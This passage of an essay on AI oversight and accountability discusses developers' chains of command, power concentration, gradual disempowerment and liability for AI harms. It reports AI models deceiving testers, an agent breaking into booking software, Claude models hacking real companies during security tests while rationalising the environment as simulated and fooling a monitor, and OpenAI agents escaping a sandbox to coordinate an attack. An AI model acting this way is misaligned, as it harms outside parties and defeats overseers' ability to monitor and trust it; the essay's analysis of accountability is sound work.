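Companies also build a chain of command into their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave. Both rank the company that made the model above the business that deploys it (the "developer" in the Model Spec), and that business above the user. Web pages, files and emails that a model reads while working have no authority of their own, so the model shouldn't treat "send me the password" in an email as an order.

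This means the online shop can tell its agent to refund no more than €50, and a customer who claims to be the manager can't change that. Under Claude's constitution, a business can narrow what the model does but can't turn it against its users. For example, the model should still tell users what it can't help them with, and direct them to emergency services if someone's life is in danger.

Claude's constitution gives very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down or retrained. The Model Spec likewise forbids OpenAI's models from pursuing self-preservation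 or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own.

The constitution relies on Anthropic's official decision-making to settle disagreements about such corrections. If someone steals the model or an employee bypasses the official process, Claude should stop helping. This gives some protection against a rogue engineer, but much less against a bad decision the company makes through that process. A regulator who wants to stop the model normally has to go through the company, because the model has no independent duty to obey regulators.

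These are also only instructions about how a model should behave. GPT-6.1 Astra tried to deceive its testers even though its developer had published rules against deception. A stop button that depends on the model's cooperation is therefore weaker than one that cuts off the model's computers or its access to other systems.

### Knowledge, a mandate and a stake

The choice of institution reflects a disagreement about legitimacy, meaning what gives someone the right to decide for others. Developers know the most about their systems, states can claim a mandate from voters, and the people affected have the most at stake. Many of those people neither work for a developer nor vote in the country where it is based. A nurse in Nairobi, for example, may depend on an American model every day but have no say over the company or its regulators.

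The case for giving developers the power to stop a system is strongest when the decision must be quick and depends on technical knowledge. But developers, like expert interpreters, don't gain the right to decide that others should bear a risk by knowing how large it is. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* makes a similar complaint about companies' rules for their models. It praises Claude's constitution as the most thoughtful document of its kind, but objects that Anthropic can rewrite it at any time without anyone else's consent.

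The essay contrasts this with Arbitrum, a blockchain network whose users vote on its rules. Changing Arbitrum's constitution takes 37 days and requires a turnout of at least 4.5 per cent. But the essay, which draws on its author's work there, also describes a spending plan that passed because its supporters held enough voting tokens, with only about a tenth of those eligible taking part. A formal vote doesn't give the people affected much power if wealth determines how many votes each person gets.

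A 37-day wait could also be dangerous. If a company discovers that its model helps people make a biological weapon, it should change the rules the same day. The delay makes more sense for changes that loosen a safeguard. A company could be allowed to tighten its rules immediately but required to publish and explain any loosening in advance and give an outside body time to object.

The state's mandate also has gaps. Voters rarely choose a government because of its AI policy, and no national government represents everyone a widely used model affects. A court or regulator can hear complaints from foreigners, and a citizens' assembly can include people from several countries, but someone must still decide how much weight their views carry.

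### When a few people control the machines

The most alarming reason to divide power is that a few people who control very capable AI could use it to take over a country. In the past, anyone attempting this needed help from soldiers, police officers and officials, who could stop it if enough of them refused. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one person, fewer people could refuse.

Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) opens with a 1976 passage in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". This technical control mattered little when a program ran on one machine, but it would matter a great deal if the program ran an army's drones or a tax office.

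Such influence could be hard to see. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, acknowledged in 2025 that its model Grok had aligned itself with what Musk might have said on a topic. This shows that a model can lean towards its owner's views, though it is far less serious than a coup. A deliberate hidden loyalty could be much harder to find, especially if the people looking for it worked for the owner.

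Claude's constitution tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. This rule is useful, but the company that wrote it can also train a model without it, so there should also be checks that no single leader can remove. Several people should have to approve each decision to train a model or change its instructions, and outsiders should be able to inspect the records. Independent testers should look for hidden loyalties before a government gives a model control over weapons or police work. Courts and legislatures need their own technical staff so that they don't depend on the system they are supposed to restrain.

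Having several capable companies also helps, since each company's power checks the others'. OpenAI makes this argument when it credits competition with preventing a concentration of power, though it also benefits from the argument as one of those companies.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both depend on them. People have influence through their deliberate choices as voters and consumers, but also because companies need workers and states need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending.

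If AI does most of the work, wages fall as a share of the economy, and workers have less money and bargaining power. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics, which makes it harder for citizens to pass laws that protect themselves. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designer's intentions isn't enough.

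They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a basic income, but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems compete with them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

One objection is that people who don't work can still have political power. Pensioners earn no wages, yet political parties compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies that depend on workers, and often share those workers' interests. Countries with oil offer a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people's work. Some of these countries are dictatorships, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if people build them first.

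Law is one of the institutions at risk. Kolt expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce laws, possibly including the ones that govern AI. Much of the law's authority rests on people having made it. If AI drafts the rules, advises the judge and summarises the complaints, a human signature at the end may carry no more authority than approval given without reading.

This danger calls for a different division of power, because more auditors inside AI companies won't help if every company is replacing people at the same time. Governments would need common rules that stop firms from gaining an advantage by removing human oversight. They would also have to reserve some decisions for people, such as changing the law or shutting down a public AI system. Citizens would need a share of the wealth that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

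### Fast to stop, slow to restart

Competition among several companies makes it harder for one group to seize power, but it also drives the companies to remove people who slow them down. A single world authority could end the race, but whoever captured it could stop every system except their own. Common rules for separately owned companies are a reasonable compromise. The authority that enforces them should be able to halt a system but not operate it, and a court should check that the authority treats similar systems alike.

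The number of bodies that must agree to block a release also matters. Suppose a company's safety team, an auditor and a regulator each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and object to 10 per cent of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If any one of them can block a release, only about 3 per cent of dangerous models get through, but together they block 27 per cent of safe ones. If two must agree, they block about 3 per cent of safe models, but 22 per cent of dangerous ones get through.

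A temporary pause is a compromise between these. Any of the three could stop a model for two weeks, and two would have to agree to keep it stopped for longer. The pause helps only if they use it to share evidence. If everyone keeps their original opinion, the same 22 per cent of dangerous models get through two weeks later. In practice, the three would also tend to make the same mistakes, because the auditor and regulator would rely partly on the company's own tests.

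Raising an agreed ceiling on capability is less urgent than stopping a dangerous model, so it can involve more people. A legislature could take several months to decide, hear from a citizens' assembly and require the developers to defend their safeguards in public. It would be under pressure to hurry because a foreign government might raise its own ceiling first.

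## Who answers when oversight fails?

When an AI system causes harm that oversight should have prevented, each person involved should answer for what they could have controlled. The organisation that chose to run the system should pay for the damage even if no single person was at fault. In practice, blame can easily fall on whoever was closest to the accident, even if they controlled very little.

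### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the usual rule for machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator answers for what it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer answers. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Responsibility falls on whoever had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.

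Machines that keep learning while in use don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable even if nothing is broken. The manufacturer couldn't predict what the lift would learn, and nobody in the building told it to ignore the 34th floor. Nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to be justly held responsible for it, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept the gap.

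Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because the law can make someone pay for harm without blaming them.

### Blame, payment and explanation

One reply to Matthias is that whoever decided to install the lift is responsible. The owner couldn't have predicted this particular wait, but could have known that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes get things wrong. Matthias accepts part of this, since he allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. But the owner is to blame only if the decision was careless. If the lift saves thousands of people time every day and the owner knew of no serious risk, installing it was reasonable, and the executive still has nobody to blame.

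Some philosophers think there is too much responsibility for what a system does, rather than too little, because designers, managers, buyers and users all contribute to it. They may be right, but when many people are each partly responsible, each can blame the others.

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm whether or not it was careless, so no one has to prove who was at fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether this rule should apply to AI agents, or whether companies should pay only if they failed to take reasonable precautions. In one of its examples, an Australian man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's place. Under strict liability, that customer would have to show that the agent caused the loss, but not what the company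 should have done differently.

Compensation doesn't solve every problem, though. A family compensated for a wrongly refused benefit may still never learn why the office refused it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in responsibility: there may be no one to blame, people may be unable to explain what happened, a public body may be unable to justify its decision to citizens, and those who build or use a system may not feel obliged to prevent harm.

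An organisation can also take responsibility in advance, by agreeing before a system starts that it will explain and pay for whatever the system does. This suits unpredictable systems, because it doesn't depend on anyone having foreseen the particular harm. The arrangement is fair only if whoever accepts the responsibility also has power over the system. Otherwise a company could have a junior employee accept responsibility for a system they can't control.

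### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that should have kept the reactor cool. Newspapers blamed human error, and even the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about a pipe that kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had also followed instructions to take shortcuts when testing the valves, which saved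 the managers time and money. The operators did make the accident worse, but newspaper headlines left out the people whose decisions had shaped the situation the operators faced.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Chiodo and colleagues reconstruct the last seconds from the official investigation:

- From 6 seconds before impact, the safety driver, an Uber employee, was looking down, allegedly at her phone.
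- At 5.6 seconds, the software detected the pedestrian. Its programmers hadn't prepared it for people crossing outside a crossing, so it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other".
- At 1.5 seconds, it first predicted a collision.
- At 0.2 seconds, it gave the driver her first warning.
- At 0.02 seconds, she took the wheel.

When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its warning came too late to help the safety driver, because people need about 0.2 seconds just to react. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without giving her anything to do, yet Uber expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. She was held criminally liable, and Chiodo and colleagues object that the law didn't hold Uber accountable.

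Elish's idea only partly fits the driver, who had a working brake and might have had several seconds to use it if she had been watching the road. It is fair to hold her responsible for looking away, but she didn't decide how the software would classify pedestrians, how late the warning would come or how long one person should watch an uneventful road. If the law holds only the driver responsible, a company can respond to a death by replacing the driver and changing nothing else.

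### Four break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Here, no single employee was close enough to be an obvious scapegoat. Each test required a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the test machines to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had noticed.

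The four models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model went on to steal credentials and get into a database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Its reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
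- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so the good ending may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as people intend. Its harsher September assessment found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the environment was real, the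 model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### Who could have prevented them?

Irregular built the test environments and chose a fictional name that a real company was already using. Anthropic wrote prompts that set no limits on where the models could look. Either could have checked the internet connection before the tests began.

The people running the tests also had plenty of time to step in, since the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched only some high-risk tests in real time. Otherwise it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

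Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. It chose the other version, mainly because employees found it more usable, although it did slightly worse in alignment tests. The company now thinks that leaving out those exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

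Claude carried out the attacks, but it can't compensate anyone, and retraining it is more a repair than a punishment. If Anthropic could put all the blame on Claude, the company would avoid responsibility for a model it trained.

Matthias's account leaves hardly any responsibility gap for the break-ins as a whole, because people could have closed the connection. It may leave one for the details, since nobody could have predicted that Mythos 5 would find a disposable email service and use it to publish malware. But even that excuse is limited, because Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in its reports on earlier models.

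If responsibility comes from the decision to run a system, Anthropic bears most of it. It chose to have the models attack computers, and it ran them without the safeguards its public models have. Researchers cited in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) argue that companies that remove such safeguards could do more to contain their tests.

Under strict liability, the affected organisations could claim compensation from Anthropic without proving which mistake let the models out, and Anthropic could then try to recover part of the money from Irregular. Taking responsibility in advance would have meant agreeing who checks the connection before each run. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is better than blaming its partner, but Anthropic said it only after the harm. It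 now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every test, and to tell the model explicitly what it may attack.

Elish's argument is a reason not to blame only whoever set up the machines incorrectly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than to four separate model failures. The supply-chain problem explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

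The law is less settled. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that plaintiffs in US civil lawsuits would probably have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier to prove as such incidents become more common. The federal computer-crime law requires intent, which is hard to show if no person told the AI to attack a real company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too, because it is unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

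When nobody can establish whose mistake caused a harm, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Workers had developed a deadly cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords divided the liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. If someone worked ten years for one employer, six for another and four for a third, with equal exposure each year, the employers would owe 50, 30 and 20 per cent. A court can count years of exposure, but it has no similar unit for comparing an open connection with a poor training decision, so the shares in an AI case would be rough estimates.

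### When is it fair to blame an overseer?

Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, where radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody would blame the technician, who couldn't see the hole or react in time. An overseer needs the authority to stop a system and enough time to use it. If an employer provides neither, the employer should answer for the result.

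A fair judgement also requires a record of what the overseer saw. Suppose the nurse in the emergency department lets a patient wait, and the log later shows a dangerously low oxygen reading. If the software displayed that reading only on a second screen that she had no reason to open, the log makes her look more careless than she was. Even a detailed record may not show whose input mattered most, because of the trade-off between explanation and responsibility that Chiodo and colleagues describe.

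Investigators can't rely only on what an AI system writes about its own actions. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Records should therefore keep the actions and their results separate from the system's explanation of them.

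Overseers who stop a system also need protection, because people can see what the stop cost but not the harm it prevented. If the grid engineer's managers complain that her veto cost them €30,000, they should judge her by what she could have known that evening, and someone whose budget didn't suffer should review the decision. A company that dismisses people for stopping its systems can't fairly blame the next overseer for failing to intervene.

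### What a signature promises

When a doctor signs a diagnosis or an engineer signs a bridge design, others can assume that a qualified person has checked the work and will answer for it. Expert sign-off is hard to require for an AI system that is used because no expert is available. Matthias rejects such a requirement for a learning system that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist, because the system would be unnecessary if an expert were there to verify each diagnosis.

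That conclusion is too hasty, because a pathologist elsewhere could check images over the internet, and hospitals that have experts also use AI to save time. But the pathologist may not have time to check every result. Suppose the system examines 600 samples a day and she needs five minutes for each. She can check 96 in eight hours. If she signs all 600 results, she accepts responsibility for 504 diagnoses she hasn't checked, and her signatures on those provide no oversight.

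It would be more honest for her to sign only the 96 she examined, including those the system found doubtful. The hospital's medical director could sign a separate statement that the system is accurate enough to handle the rest alone. The director's role would then be closer to that of the bridge engineer, who approves a design before anyone crosses and doesn't inspect each car. But a software update can change an AI system overnight, so the director's approval should expire whenever the system changes significantly. She and the director must also both be free to refuse to sign.

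### Licences, insurance and personal liability

A licence would let an outside body test overseers before they start work and remove those who prove careless. It could also help an honest overseer resist pressure, because a manager who wanted a quick approval couldn't ask an unqualified colleague instead. But general training does little against automation bias, so a written exam would be poor evidence of competence. Candidates should be tested on whether they can find planted errors in realistic work without rejecting too many correct results. Licensing makes sense for people who oversee power grids or medical systems, but not for someone who approves €50 refunds.

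Personal liability gives overseers a reason to take care, but it does little to compensate victims. An overseer who earns €50,000 a year would need 100 years' salary to pay for €5 million of damage. The company should therefore be liable and carry insurance. An insurer might charge less if the company regularly tests its overseers, although insurers will find it hard to price cover for new systems that have produced few claims.

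Liability can also make overseers too cautious, as with a grid engineer who is blamed only for blackouts. Chiodo and colleagues would blame the human only for deliberate malice or serious negligence, and even then they expect designers to have built in safeguards against such behaviour. That seems a sensible limit on personal liability. Employers can deal with ordinary mistakes through training or a change of duties.

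### Who reviews the overseers?

Audits can find weak oversight before it causes harm. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, and METR later did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another research group, finding new weaknesses at both companies. But auditors can miss situations they haven't thought of. For example, Anthropic's own checks before release had never included a security exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

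Someone also has to check the overseers' individual decisions. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, which left those exercises in use too long. Having a colleague recheck decisions blind, as in the hiring example, could reveal such mistakes sooner.

Courts can compel a company to hand over evidence and pay compensation, which most auditors can't. But they act after the harm, and only if someone brings a case, which victims can't do if they don't know they were harmed. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

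Incident investigations are better at finding out why something happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth. METR has done one such investigation on a large scale, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The investigators worked unpaid and spent six days at OpenAI, which is very little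 time for so much material.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous, with eight weeks of wide access and the option of an extension. METR had not listed a report on the four incidents by 23 November, but preparations for the review had already uncovered the fourth incident. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found it in a set that its first search had missed.

Investigators and courts can interfere with each other's work. An engineer who expects to be sued has good reason to say little about a connection she forgot to check, and other companies may then repeat the mistake. One solution is to let employees describe ordinary mistakes to investigators without punishment, while victims claim compensation from the company, which would have to pay even if its engineer had done nothing wrong. Courts would still deal with deliberate harm and serious negligence.
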